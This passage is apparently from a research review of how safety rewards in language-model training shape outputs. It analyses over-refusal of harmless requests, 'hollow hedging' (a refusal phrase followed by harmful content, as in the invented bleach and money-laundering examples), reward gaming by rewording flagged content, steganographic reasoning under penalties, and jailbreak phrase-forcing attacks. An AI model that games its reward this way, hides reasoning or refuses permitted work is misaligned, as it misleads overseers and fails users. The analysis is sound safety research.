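Suppressing words still helps when a slur causes much of the harm, because a colder, politer sentence is an improvement even if some hostility remains. Human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues support this for short continuations of web text. For the same reason, the gains from RELC and TOLE on similar text are probably partly real, even though nearly all the measurements came from classifiers.

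Developers can also want a model to avoid certain words while keeping the content. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers a model away from toxic words while it writes, without retraining it. When asked about the history of a swear word or why racial slurs do harm, the steered model gave much the same explanation as before but censored or garbled some of the words. The paper calls this the ideal outcome, which is true for those questions. It would be a failure for a request for instructions on hurting someone, because the instructions would still be intact with a few words blanked out.

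Suppression also helps when a penalty on some words carries over to others with the same meaning, as apparently happened in part with the token penalties of Coalson and colleagues. But their continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so the result concerns insults and stereotypes and doesn't establish that penalising a weapon's name would make a model less likely to write several paragraphs of instructions.

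### Three conditions for rewording

The formula for the best policy under a KL charge suggests when rewording is likely. Dividing the probability of a harmful answer in new words by that of a harmless answer gives

odds after training = odds before training × exp((h − s) ÷ b)

Here h is the extra reward for the harmful content from some other part of the training objective, s is the penalty the reworded answer still receives, and b is the weight of the KL penalty, as before. Rewording is therefore likely when the task still rewards the content (h is large), the policy already gives synonyms substantial probability (the odds before training are high), and the scorer fails to detect them (s is small).

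Whether a model gains reward by keeping the penalised content may explain much of the disagreement in the evidence. A model that continues a web text gets no reward for keeping an insult, and people judged that its output did become less toxic. A system trained to detoxify comments earns part of its reward by keeping the meaning, and it learns to reword. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that small models penalised for particular strings in their reasoning used other strings and went on solving the task in the same way. The tasks were harmless and built so that the penalised words carried information the models needed, which limits what the result implies for safety training. A chatbot can usually decline a harmful request, and whether it gains anything by complying depends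 on how much the helpfulness part of its reward favours harmful answers.

How many synonyms a model can use depends on the kind of harm as well as on the model. Following somebody home can be described in many ordinary ways, so a penalty on "stalk" leaves the model plenty of alternatives it is likely to use. A precise technical term may have few substitutes that a reader would understand, so a model that avoids it may have to drop some of the content, unless a vaguer term such as "the compound" is enough.

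What the scorer misses is the easiest of the three to measure, because a developer can paraphrase harmful answers and run the substitution test before any training. Small changes in the remaining penalty can have a large effect. With the odds of 5 to 3 from the earlier example with three answers, a bonus of 0.2 for the content and a KL weight of 0.1, a reworded answer that still receives a penalty of 0.1 ends up with 82% of the probability once the original word has almost disappeared. If the penalty is 0.4, it ends up with 18%.

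## Rewards for refusal phrases, hollow hedging and over-refusal

A model can earn a bonus for a safe-sounding phrase just by adding the phrase, whereas avoiding a penalty on words requires finding other words. According to the fourth premise, training on such bonuses yields more refusals, warnings and caveats without a matching change in the content the model provides. Rewards for refusing can clearly make a model decline harmless requests, but measured cases of refusal phrases around unchanged harmful content are hard to find.

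### Four responses and their scores

Suppose a reward gives +1 for a stock refusal phrase and −1 for each flagged word. A user complains about a noisy neighbour and asks what happens when people mix bleach with other cleaning products. The question could come from malice or from worry, and the model might respond in four ways.

| Response | Refusal phrase | Flagged words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
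| "I cannot help with that." | yes | 0 | +1 |
| "I cannot help with that", then a plan for making the neighbour ill, in bland words | yes | 0 | +1 |
| A warning never to mix them, because the mixture can release chlorine, with advice to air the room | no | 1 | −1 |
| The same plan, bluntly worded | no | 2 | −2 |

The first score trains the model to refuse, which is right if the user means harm but unhelpful if he is asking because he has just cleaned his bathroom. The second score equals the first, so the model gains nothing by stopping after the refusal phrase. The third response is the most useful, but it scores two points lower than no answer. Replacing "chlorine" with "a dangerous gas" would recover one of those points but make the warning less informative. Only the fourth score looks right, but the model can still gain three points without changing the substance of the plan, two by rewording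 it and one by putting a refusal in front.

The next table uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to show the effect of these rewards. It assumes that the original model gives the four responses with probabilities of 20%, 2%, 28% and 50%. The last two columns add a helpfulness reward of 1 for every response that answers the question, even if the answer is harmful. All the figures are invented.

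| Response | Before training | Phrase reward only, b = 0.5 | With helpfulness reward, b = 0.5 | With helpfulness reward, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 20% | 88% | 51% | 15% |
| Refusal phrase, then the plan | 2% | 9% | 37% | 84% |
| Useful safety answer | 28% | 2% | 10% | under 1% |
| Blunt plan | 50% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| All harmful responses | 52% | 9% | 40% | 84% |

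The phrase reward alone mostly produces over-refusal. It also greatly reduces harm, because the original model seldom gives the plan after refusing. When a second reward favours the content, hollow hedging becomes the main result, because a refusal followed by the plan earns both rewards. Hollow hedging also increases as the weight b on the KL penalty shrinks. The useful answer becomes less common in every column.

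Placing the bonus on the phrase itself also means that, if the phrase opens the response, every later token has a return of zero, whether the model stops there or continues with the plan. A judge that read the whole response could still penalise the continuation.

### Rewarding refusal sentences directly

MOSA (middle-token safety alignment), the method in *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025), comes close to this scheme. It trains a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks, fills them in over a fixed number of steps, and can use the text on both sides of a blank. MOSA rewards the model for making a fixed refusal sentence likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens of its response.

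At each training step, the method draws one sentence at random from a list of refusals, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question", and one from a list of harmful continuations. It slides each sentence s along the window and keeps the position k where the model finds it most likely:

score(s) = maximum over k of the sum over j of log P(token j of s at position k + j − 1)

reward = score(refusal sentence) − score(harmful sentence)

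Training maximises this reward minus 0.05 times the KL divergence from the original model. The reward depends only on the probabilities of set sentences, not on the text the model writes, so it gives no direct credit for an equally clear refusal that is not on the list. The reward rose to between 15 and 18 during training. A difference of 15 means that the refusal sentence at its best position was about three million times as likely as the harmful sentence at its best position.

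Two experiments on LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, motivated the choice of the middle. Xie and colleagues first forced phrases into its responses to 100 harmful questions. After an agreeable opening such as "Sure, I can assist you", the model often gave a short response that returned to refusing. A procedural phrase such as "The next step involves", placed 40 or more tokens in, often made the model abandon a refusal it had already begun, and the attack worked better the later the phrase came. The phrases differed as well as the positions, so comparing the opening with the middle doesn't isolate the effect of position. The researchers then optimised the prompt to make the model produce chosen phrases itself, which succeeded in 33% of cases at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. Diffusion models can in principle fill blanks in any order, but LLaDA worked mostly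 from left to right, which leaves an attacker little direct influence over the middle.

Each refusal sentence on the list also ends with a marker that stops the response, so if an attack gets past the opening, the harmful text should break off after a few dozen words.

Xie and colleagues trained on 3,000 harmful questions and tested the result against eight attacks. The table shows their figures on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over the eight attacks, along with scores for mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

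| Model | Attacks that succeed, judged on content | Attacks that succeed, StrongREJECT rule | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 67% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| Refusals rewarded at the start | 30% | 25% | 67.4 | 68.2 | 29.6 |
| MOSA | 7% | 7% | 68.3 | 65.9 | 30.4 |

These results count against the fourth premise if the judges could recognise a refusal without substance, and one of them probably could. That judge was GPT-4.1, instructed to rate the practical danger of a response from 1 to 5, whatever its tone. A score above 3 counted as a successful attack, so a refusal followed by usable instructions should count as one. The StrongREJECT rule is much less informative because it counts an attack as successful only when the response contains no refusal, so a response that refused and then complied could pass as safe.

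The content judge flagged about as many successful attacks as the StrongREJECT rule. It should have flagged far more if MOSA had produced many refusals with harmful content attached, though the comparison is rough because the two use different thresholds. The researchers also checked the content judge against five people and found that it matched them on 92% of responses, but those responses came from an ordinary model, Llama 2, and presumably contained few mid-answer refusals.

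Harmful text could still precede the refusal, because the window starts at the 20th token and a brief instruction can fit in 20 to 60 tokens. Xie and colleagues report that when an attack got the model to start complying, the refusal appeared a few steps later and the rest of the response became "quirky and incoherent". This protects people from the attack, but partly by garbling the answer, which is different from the model learning to decline.

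The experiments do not test for over-refusal. All 3,000 training questions were harmful, so nothing in training except the KL penalty taught the model when to leave out the refusal. The mathematics, knowledge and programming scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but not whether it would refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as a worried parent's question about chlorine.

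### Why an early refusal can be worth rewarding

Ordinary language models write strictly from left to right, so a refusal phrase can strongly affect what follows. Once a response has begun with "I cannot", the most likely continuation is the rest of a refusal. In the first results column of the table of invented probabilities, a reward that ignored the plan cut harm from 52% to 9% because only one refusal in eleven went on to give the plan.

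Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the tokens that carry this effect. They had the safety-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful questions, then ran both that version and its untuned base model over the answers. At every position they compared the probability that each model gave to every token v in the vocabulary:

d(v) = average of [P(v) in the tuned model − P(v) in the base model]

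The ten tokens with the largest average difference were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of them could come from a sentence like "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide such…", and none names anything dangerous. So on harmful questions, safety tuning's effect on individual word choices is concentrated in the language of refusal.

Wang and colleagues then changed the base model's probabilities for the top 50 tokens while it answered other harmful requests. Before any change, 33.5% of the attacks succeeded.

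| Change | Top 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to each token's logit | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Forbid the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 148, and here that happened at every step of the response. This crude push towards refusal words nearly eliminated successful attacks, which is the strongest evidence for rewarding phrases. But a model pushed this hard towards "I" and "cannot" may not write sensible answers to anything, and the experiment covered only harmful requests. The judge may also have been lenient. Wang and colleagues name Llama Guard 3, a guard model, as the judge for their safety evaluations, and Feng and colleagues found that adding a refusal to a harmful response can change some guard models' verdicts.

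Forbidding the tokens had a much smaller effect, an increase of eight points. The paper concludes that the model can't find other tokens for rejecting unsafe requests, but 58.5% of the attacks still failed. The phrases are apparently very effective at producing a safe response, but the model can also produce one without them.

The same tokens help preserve safety when customers retrain a model on their own data. The researchers fine-tuned the safety-tuned Qwen model on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. Afterwards, attacks from the HarmBench collection succeeded about 95% of the time, up from 7%. As the model learned to comply, its probabilities for the safety tokens fell.

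The remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's probabilities for the 50 tokens drift from those of the original model. The penalty is heavier for tokens with a larger d(v) and doesn't apply to tokens outside the 50. With this penalty, attack success ranged from 13.5% to 29.5%, depending on the task. Accuracy was within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on two tasks and about three points lower on the third. The penalty seems to work because it protects the first few tokens, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply.

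It is less clear how much of this is due to choosing the right tokens. When the researchers built the method in stages on a news-classification task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left HarmBench success at 73%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens reduced that to 69%, and weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the original model's input. In a harmful training example, that input is a harmful request followed by the start of a compliant answer, which makes the original model less likely to refuse. The method therefore mixes in predictions that the original model makes from the answer so far, without the request.

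Wang and colleagues also avoid a problem with any flat bonus. They hold the model's probability of "cannot" to what a safety-tuned model would give at that point, which is close to zero for a sum about apples. A bonus of +1 for every refusal phrase would be as large for the sum as for a harmful request. Their results therefore support protecting refusals that a model already makes in the right places, but give much weaker support for rewarding refusal words everywhere.

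### Rules that take the bonus away

Developers can specify in the rating instructions whether a refusal phrase earns any reward. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about images. It uses GPT-4o to score harmlessness from −3 to 3. Under the evaluation prompt, a bare rejection such as "I can't answer" must always get 0. A refusal with a little reasoning or guidance can get 1, one with a meaningful attempt to discourage harm can get 2, and a 3 should be extremely rare. Harmful responses get −1 to −3. The paper's description of its training data is slightly looser and places basic rejections at 0 or 1.

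This scale ranks the four responses about cleaning products sensibly. The safety answer can get 2, the bare refusal gets 0, and both versions of the plan get negative scores, so the model still does better by refusing than by causing harm. Under the same prompt, a simple refusal also gets 0 for helpfulness, so the model gains nothing from the refusal phrase on either score.

However, the rule moves the incentive to explanations, which a model can also produce by rote. One of the paper's examples asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. Before training, the model answered "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Afterwards it called manipulation unethical and recommended communication, collaboration and empathy. The judge considered the second response safer, although neither helps the user manipulate anybody and they differ only in the amount of good advice. The judge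 that compared the trained models used the same prompt, so the reported 34.2% improvement in safety may partly consist of longer explanations. Ji and colleagues did not train a second model with a bonus for bare refusals, which would have isolated the effect of the rule.

OpenAI had earlier tried to specify refusals in more detail. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour down into yes-or-no statements about a response. It contains a short apology, for instance, or it states that the model can't comply, criticises the user, or provides at least part of what the user asked for. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

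R = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

with a weight w for every statement. At first sight this resembles the scheme with the cleaning products, since "I'm sorry" and "I can't help with that" are the paper's own examples of two statements. The difference lies in how the researchers set the weights. For each request they generated an ideal response, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one, and fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank them in that order. If the request calls for a refusal, a brief apology with a statement of inability ranks highest, and any response with forbidden content ranks lowest, even if it also refuses. If the request is harmless, refusing is itself the unacceptable response.

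A plain sum could reproduce this ranking only with a penalty for forbidden content large enough to outweigh both bonuses. Mu and colleagues also include statements about combinations, such as the probability that a response is "ideal", which they obtain by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. A refusal followed by the plan scores close to zero on that statement, because one of the parts is false. (Some newer rewards multiply whole scores for safety and helpfulness in a similar way.)

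Researchers compared three large models. One was trained only on helpfulness data, one was also trained on human safety ratings, and one was trained with the rules. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
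| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human ratings produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. An earlier model, from the first round of training on human ratings, had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this failure to the data. Although annotators had instructions to collect varied responses, the ratings for harmless requests included too few refusals with low scores, so the reward model had not learned to penalise refusals of harmless requests.

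This is the clearest case of a reward training a model to refuse regardless of the request. The reward covered whole responses, so the result isn't evidence against localised bonuses in particular, but a localised bonus would need the same correction. A scorer given only the refusal sentence can't make that correction, because whether the sentence deserves a reward depends on what the user asked.

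A weak grader can still misjudge responses even if it reads the whole conversation. Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes, and the smallest was right on only 44% of the statements in a hand-labelled test set, compared with 94% for the largest. The models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, while safety stayed about constant. The researchers suggest that a small grader mostly encourages refusing.

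They also report that human raters sometimes gave surface credit. When ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred those that included a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. If a reward model learns that preference, a chatbot can earn credit for including the number without checking where the user lives.

### Caveats around unchanged content

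To demonstrate hollow hedging, the other half of the premise, a researcher would have to show that training added refusals or warnings, and that the content left after removing them was as harmful as before training. None of these works does that for a localised bonus.

One example of hollow hedging appears in Ji and colleagues' paper, where a user asks how to get past the security measures shown in a picture. Before the safety training, the model's response lists phishing, malware and software vulnerabilities, then adds that bypassing security is illegal and unethical. The caveat doesn't retract anything, though the list is too general to help a burglar or a hacker much. GPT-4o correctly preferred the trained model's reply, which recommends strong passwords and regular updates. Its stated reason was that the earlier response gave no meaningful guidance against the harmful techniques, and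 it didn't mention the caveat. Because the hollow caveat appeared before the safety training, the training can't have caused it.

*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) also reports that models added warnings without writing less. It gave six models 17 prompts about each of 400 books, and the models almost never refused. Between 38% and 52% of their responses about restricted books contained cautionary language, compared with 29% to 39% for unrestricted books. The gap ranged from 8.4 points for Claude to 15.3 for Gemini. According to the paper, the responses differed in content and framing, not length.

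The answers themselves changed, mentioning sexual content about twice as often for restricted books (87.5% against 44.5%), so this was more than hedging around unchanged answers. A note that a novel contains adult themes also gives readers information, so it may not be hollow.

A test with harmful requests, however, suggests that models don't commonly refuse and then comply. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) had a judge rate 520 responses separately on whether they refused and on how specific and usable their harmful content was. At the main threshold, no response classed as a refusal contained usable harmful content.

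The test may have missed responses that refuse and then give harmful content, because of how it defined a refusal. Under the judge's instructions, a response is a refusal if it "refuses, deflects, warns" or doesn't actually provide the harmful content, and engagement if it provides content towards the request. A response that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then gives the plan fits both descriptions. If the judge classed such responses as engagement, the remaining refusals would contain no harmful content almost by definition. A better test would record refusal phrases mechanically and show the judge only the rest of the text.

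Hollow hedging remains mostly a prediction. The invented probabilities suggest it should appear when the phrase earns a bonus, the harmful content also earns something, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the two contradict each other. MOSA rewards the phrase but not harmful content, and it also stops the response. OpenAI's rules include a helpfulness reward but rank refusals that contain forbidden content lowest. Neither experiment met the conditions under which hollow refusals should be common, so their absence there is weak evidence that they wouldn't arise elsewhere.

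### Harmless requests with alarming words

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of safe requests that look unsafe. XSTest, a handwritten collection, also includes unsafe requests in similar wording for contrast. OR-Bench is larger, with about 80,000 requests, including a particularly difficult subset of roughly 1,000.

Two safety-trained models from Mu and colleagues show that measured over-refusal depends on which collection of harmless prompts a developer uses. On 198 questions from XSTest, the model trained on human ratings answered 95.5% and the one trained with rules answered 99.5%. On the researchers' own harmless requests, which included borderline cases such as classifying harmful text, the models complied with 84% and 95% respectively. A model can do well on short questions with an obvious innocent meaning and still refuse many borderline requests.

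A benchmark score also doesn't show whether the alarming word caused the refusal, since the request might be doubtful for other reasons. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested this in *Which Words a Model Fears*. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the survey on credit assignment.) They took harmless requests that a model refused from the difficult part of OR-Bench and replaced only one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. An independent judge checked the replacements. Eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with up to 27 billion parameters, answered each request ten times.

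The single replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points, and none of those changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. This control matters because the researchers had selected requests that the models refused, and some of those refusals would disappear by chance on a second attempt. Chance should have affected both kinds of replacement equally.

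This test substitutes words in the user's request instead of in the response. The request still asked for the same thing after the substitution, so the models were responding partly to vocabulary. The effect varies greatly between models. In the least sensitive model, one synonym made almost no difference, which leaves the other words, the topic or the form of the request to explain most of its refusals.

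Zhang and colleagues studied finished models and did not vary their training, so their result does not show how the sensitivity arose. A localised bonus for refusal phrases could have caused it, but so could refusal examples in ordinary fine-tuning, or a whole-response reward like the one that made a model refuse everything in OpenAI's first run. To measure the effect of a localised bonus, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model on the same requests, one with the bonus on the refusal phrase and the other with an equal bonus for the whole response, and run the synonym test on both.

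## Rewards that follow content instead of wording

A developer who wants to avoid surface-lexical credit can change what the scorer measures, as most remedies do, or change where in the response the reward falls. The remedies target different premises, and no published remedy comes with the experiment that would show whether localisation itself was the problem.

### Scoring what the answer delivers

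OpenAI's safe-completion training targets the fourth premise, that bonuses on safe-sounding phrases buy only the phrases. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that contains no separate bonus for refusing. Two reward models read the request and the final answer. One gives a safety score s, which is 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a mild one. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

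r = h × s

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Either kind of help is enough for a high h.

The next table applies this formula to invented scores for the four responses about cleaning products. The last three columns use the same starting probabilities and KL formula as before.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward | Before training | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 |
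|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Refusal phrase, then the plan | 0 | any | 0 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Useful safety answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 28% | 67% | 91% |
| Blunt plan | 0 | any | 0 | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| All harmful responses | | | | 52% | 21% | 5% |

The useful answer now ranks first, whereas the word-based reward ranked it below a bare refusal. Adding a refusal phrase to the plan does not raise its reward, because its helpfulness is still multiplied by zero. A smaller b now lowers the harmful share to 5%, but it raised the share to 84% when the phrase bonus was combined with a helpfulness reward.

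Multiplying safety by helpfulness has a weakness that is only partly visible in the table. A harmful answer can't score below zero, so it scores no worse than a useless one, and the pressure to avoid it depends on how well the best safe answer scores. If a request has no useful safe answer and the model can only refuse, the refusal's reward of 0.2 multiplies the odds of refusing by just 2.2 at b = 0.25. A refusal that offers good alternatives, with a reward of 0.6, would multiply them by 11. Rewarding better refusals therefore also makes the model safer. However, a mild violation with a safety score of 0.7 and helpfulness of 0.9 still scores 0.63, slightly more than that good refusal.

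For their main comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Automatic graders rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, than the refusal-trained model's.

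That scale gives 1 to a hard refusal, 2 to safety education and 3 to concrete alternatives, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusals, a habit the training reward also encourages. The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. That model also gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe.

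On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model broke the policy slightly more often than the refusal-trained one, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild, because the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were generally less severe.

Both versions used rewards for the whole response, and they differed in their supervised examples as well as in the reward formula. The experiment therefore supports the combined changes over refusal training, but it doesn't directly test localised rewards or the product on its own.

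### Different rewards for harmful and harmless requests

Over-refusal has a simpler cause than hollow hedging: refusing everything is safe. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran into this while developing TARS, a method for training models that reason before they answer, in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. When they trained on harmful requests alone, the reward soon approached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

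Their solution is to mix the two kinds of request and reward them differently. On a harmful request, a moderation classifier rates the final answer for categories such as violence and hate, and the reward is

1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, otherwise 1 − highest rating

On a harmless request, a general preference model scores how well the answer completes the task. The harmless set includes requests from OR-Bench that sound dangerous. A response earns its reward only if it also has the correct format for reasoning.

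Suppose that refusing a harmful request earns 1, refusing a harmless one earns 0.2, and answering a harmless one well earns 0.8. If half of the requests are harmful, a model that refuses everything averages 0.60 and one that tells the two kinds apart averages 0.90. If 90% are harmful, the averages are 0.92 and 0.98, so learning the difference adds only 0.06 instead of 0.30. Consistent with this, when Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five mixtures, the models trained on a larger harmful share resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests.

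A bare refusal still gets the full reward on a harmful request, but so does any other answer that the classifier labels harmless, such as the paper's example of answering a question about Molotov cocktails with "Cocktails are sweet". The refusal phrase therefore earns nothing in itself, and putting it before a harmful plan doesn't help unless it changes the classifier's output.

TARS also weakens the third premise, that rewording is the easier way to avoid the penalty, because it gives no helpfulness reward for harmful requests. This sets h, the extra reward for harmful content in the earlier formula for rewording, to zero. But the threshold can also set the remaining penalty to zero. If the classifier rates the polite plan for driving out a colleague at 0.05, the plan gets the same full reward as a refusal, so training favours neither.

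Kim and colleagues measured safety with a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark and over-refusal with the harmless half of XSTest. TARS balanced the two better than supervised training, preference training or reinforcement learning without reasoning. It also resisted attacks in which a second model kept rewriting a harmful request to get past it. In the version trained on equal shares, about 94% of these attacks failed when the response had the proper format, compared with 73% for the supervised model. This suggests that the trained model wasn't relying only on the wording of requests, but it doesn't show whether the model's own answers had been reworded.

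A single preference reward for all requests gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusal as a split reward, but over a narrower range. The main benefit of the split was that developers could choose how cautious the model should be. However, it requires somebody to label every training request as harmful or harmless in advance, which is difficult for dual-use requests.

### Training the scorer on meaning

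Both designs need a scorer that recognises harm, and Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) try to build one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They start from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains a cost model on safety labels and on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. They argue that this cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response explains that it can't be done without a lockpick and recommends a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this response a harm score of 0.80, and theirs gave it 0.05.

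They trained their cost model, a version of Llama 2, on 2,500 request-response pairs, each labelled safe or unsafe. They deliberately included harmless responses with sensitive terms, such as lessons on ethical hacking. This targets the first premise by showing the scorer alarming words without harm, much as HaloGuard does.

On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF data, with both cost models trained on that collection, the difference was large:

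| Cost model | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Unsafe responses correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 422 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 22 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

The old cost model clearly flags too much, but that doesn't prove keywords are the reason. It flagged 956 of the 1,000 responses, so it would have flagged most harmless ones whatever words they contained. Pandit and colleagues offer another explanation. A model trained on comparisons must rank even two safe responses, which can push the slightly worse one above the cut-off for harm. If the old model mostly ranks responses correctly but has its cut-off in the wrong place, it would make the same errors without paying special attention to vocabulary. Moving the cut-off and recounting the errors would be an easy way to check.

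Their test on XSTest is no clearer. Both cost models rated responses to its 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests. By the paper's count, the old model was right on only 18 of the harmless requests and 14 of the harmful ones, and the new model on 225 and 187. A scorer that flagged alarming words should fail mainly on the harmless requests. Failing on 93% of both kinds suggests that the old model rated nearly everything unsafe, including refusals. If the paper counted a "safe" rating as correct for both kinds, a scorer that approved every response would have got a perfect score.

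None of these tests changes a word while holding the meaning fixed. The paper also lists as future work cost models that capture full meaning "rather than relying primarily on surface-level features". I therefore consider the claim of semantic grounding plausible but untested. The training data clearly address the heron that stalks fish, but it is less certain that they address "shadow her after work".

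The better cost model led to safer behaviour. Pandit and colleagues trained four models, pairing each of the two cost models with each of two ways to apply it. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on harm during training, whereas the new method uses a fixed weight and applies it only when the average cost exceeds a limit. People judged each model's answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests.

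| Cost model | Way of applying it | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Adjusting weight | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Old | Fixed weight | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjusting weight | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed weight | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 14 points. People judged the answers, so the gain can't come merely from wording that scores well under the new cost model. The improvement was similar when measured with an outside guard model.

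In one example from the paper, a model trained with Safe RLHF was asked how to launder money through a business. It called this illegal and not recommended, then explained that it can be done by moving the money through a series of accounts. This is hollow hedging in a model that had been through safety training, though that training assigned a cost to the whole response. The new model's answer shows a drawback of the remedy. It counts as safe, but it falsely claims that laundering money through a business is impossible because it is illegal.

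The labels also count any content that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. One answer labelled unsafe suggests secret codes, hidden messages in art and messages in bottles for the plot of a dystopian story. A scorer that follows these labels perfectly can still penalise a novelist's harmless request.

### Averaging the penalty over paraphrases

Better labels don't guarantee that a scorer will ignore wording, and neither does reading the whole response, as Feng and colleagues' test of guard models showed. A more direct remedy would build the substitution test into the reward. The scorer would rate the response along with m paraphrases of the same meaning, and the model would receive the average penalty:

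averaged penalty = [penalty(original) + penalty(paraphrase 1) + … + penalty(paraphrase m)] ÷ (m + 1)

This proposal gives every version of the same advice the same penalty. That counters the first premise, and it also counters the third, because changing the words no longer avoids the penalty. None of the training methods described so far works this way, so the proposal is untested here, though somebody may have tried it elsewhere.

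In the running example, the scorer gave "stalk" a penalty of 0.8 and "shadow" 0.1, and at b = 0.1 the best policy still gave harmful advice 38% of the time. If both versions receive the average penalty of 0.45, the harmful share drops to 6%. But if the set also contains "tail" and "follow", and the scorer gives each of them 0.05, the average is only 0.25 and the harmful share rises to 32%. Averaging makes the penalty the same for every wording in the set, but each wording the scorer misses lowers it.

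Using the highest penalty in the set instead of the average would keep the penalty at 0.8 and reduce the harmful share to about 0.2%, but it could cause more false alarms. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and its errors on different paraphrases are independent, it will flag at least one of ten versions of a harmless response 18% of the time. In practice the errors would overlap, so the true figure should be lower. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing seldom changed a guard's verdict on responses it had confidently rated safe, which is encouraging.

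The same finding may also be a problem if the model has already learned to write harmful advice so blandly that the guard confidently rates it safe. Ordinary paraphrases will probably be bland too, because a language model asked to rephrase "shadow her after work" isn't especially likely to use "stalk". The developer could instead ask for the bluntest faithful restatement, but somebody would then have to check that it hadn't added harm, using a judge other than the scorer.

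For a localised penalty, the paraphraser should change only the marked span, so that the averaged penalty can be assigned to that span. It should also sometimes paraphrase unmarked sentences, because otherwise the method will never detect harm that the scorer overlooked. With eight responses per request, as in TARS, and four paraphrases of each, the scorer would have to rate 40 texts instead of eight. If the scorer misses a harmful plan in every wording, as it might with the polite harassment of a colleague, the averaged penalty will still be zero.

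### Keeping rewards local

Models learn more slowly when only the whole response is rewarded than they do with local rewards, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a single scorer, rewarding only the whole response also produced a less safe model. A developer may therefore want to score the whole response and then divide that score among its parts.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the score in two stages. They argue that people judge responses by sentences or similar units of meaning, so assigning reward directly to single tokens mostly amplifies the scorer's noise.

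1. The method deletes one word from a sentence, up to three times with different words, and records how much the reward model's score for the whole response changes. From these changes it estimates the sentence's influence. A rule borrowed from bargaining theory then turns the influences into shares of the total reward.
2. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

As with telescoping rewards, the shares always add up to the original score, so the total is as sensitive to wording as the reward model that produced it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a reward can't correct a biased reward model.

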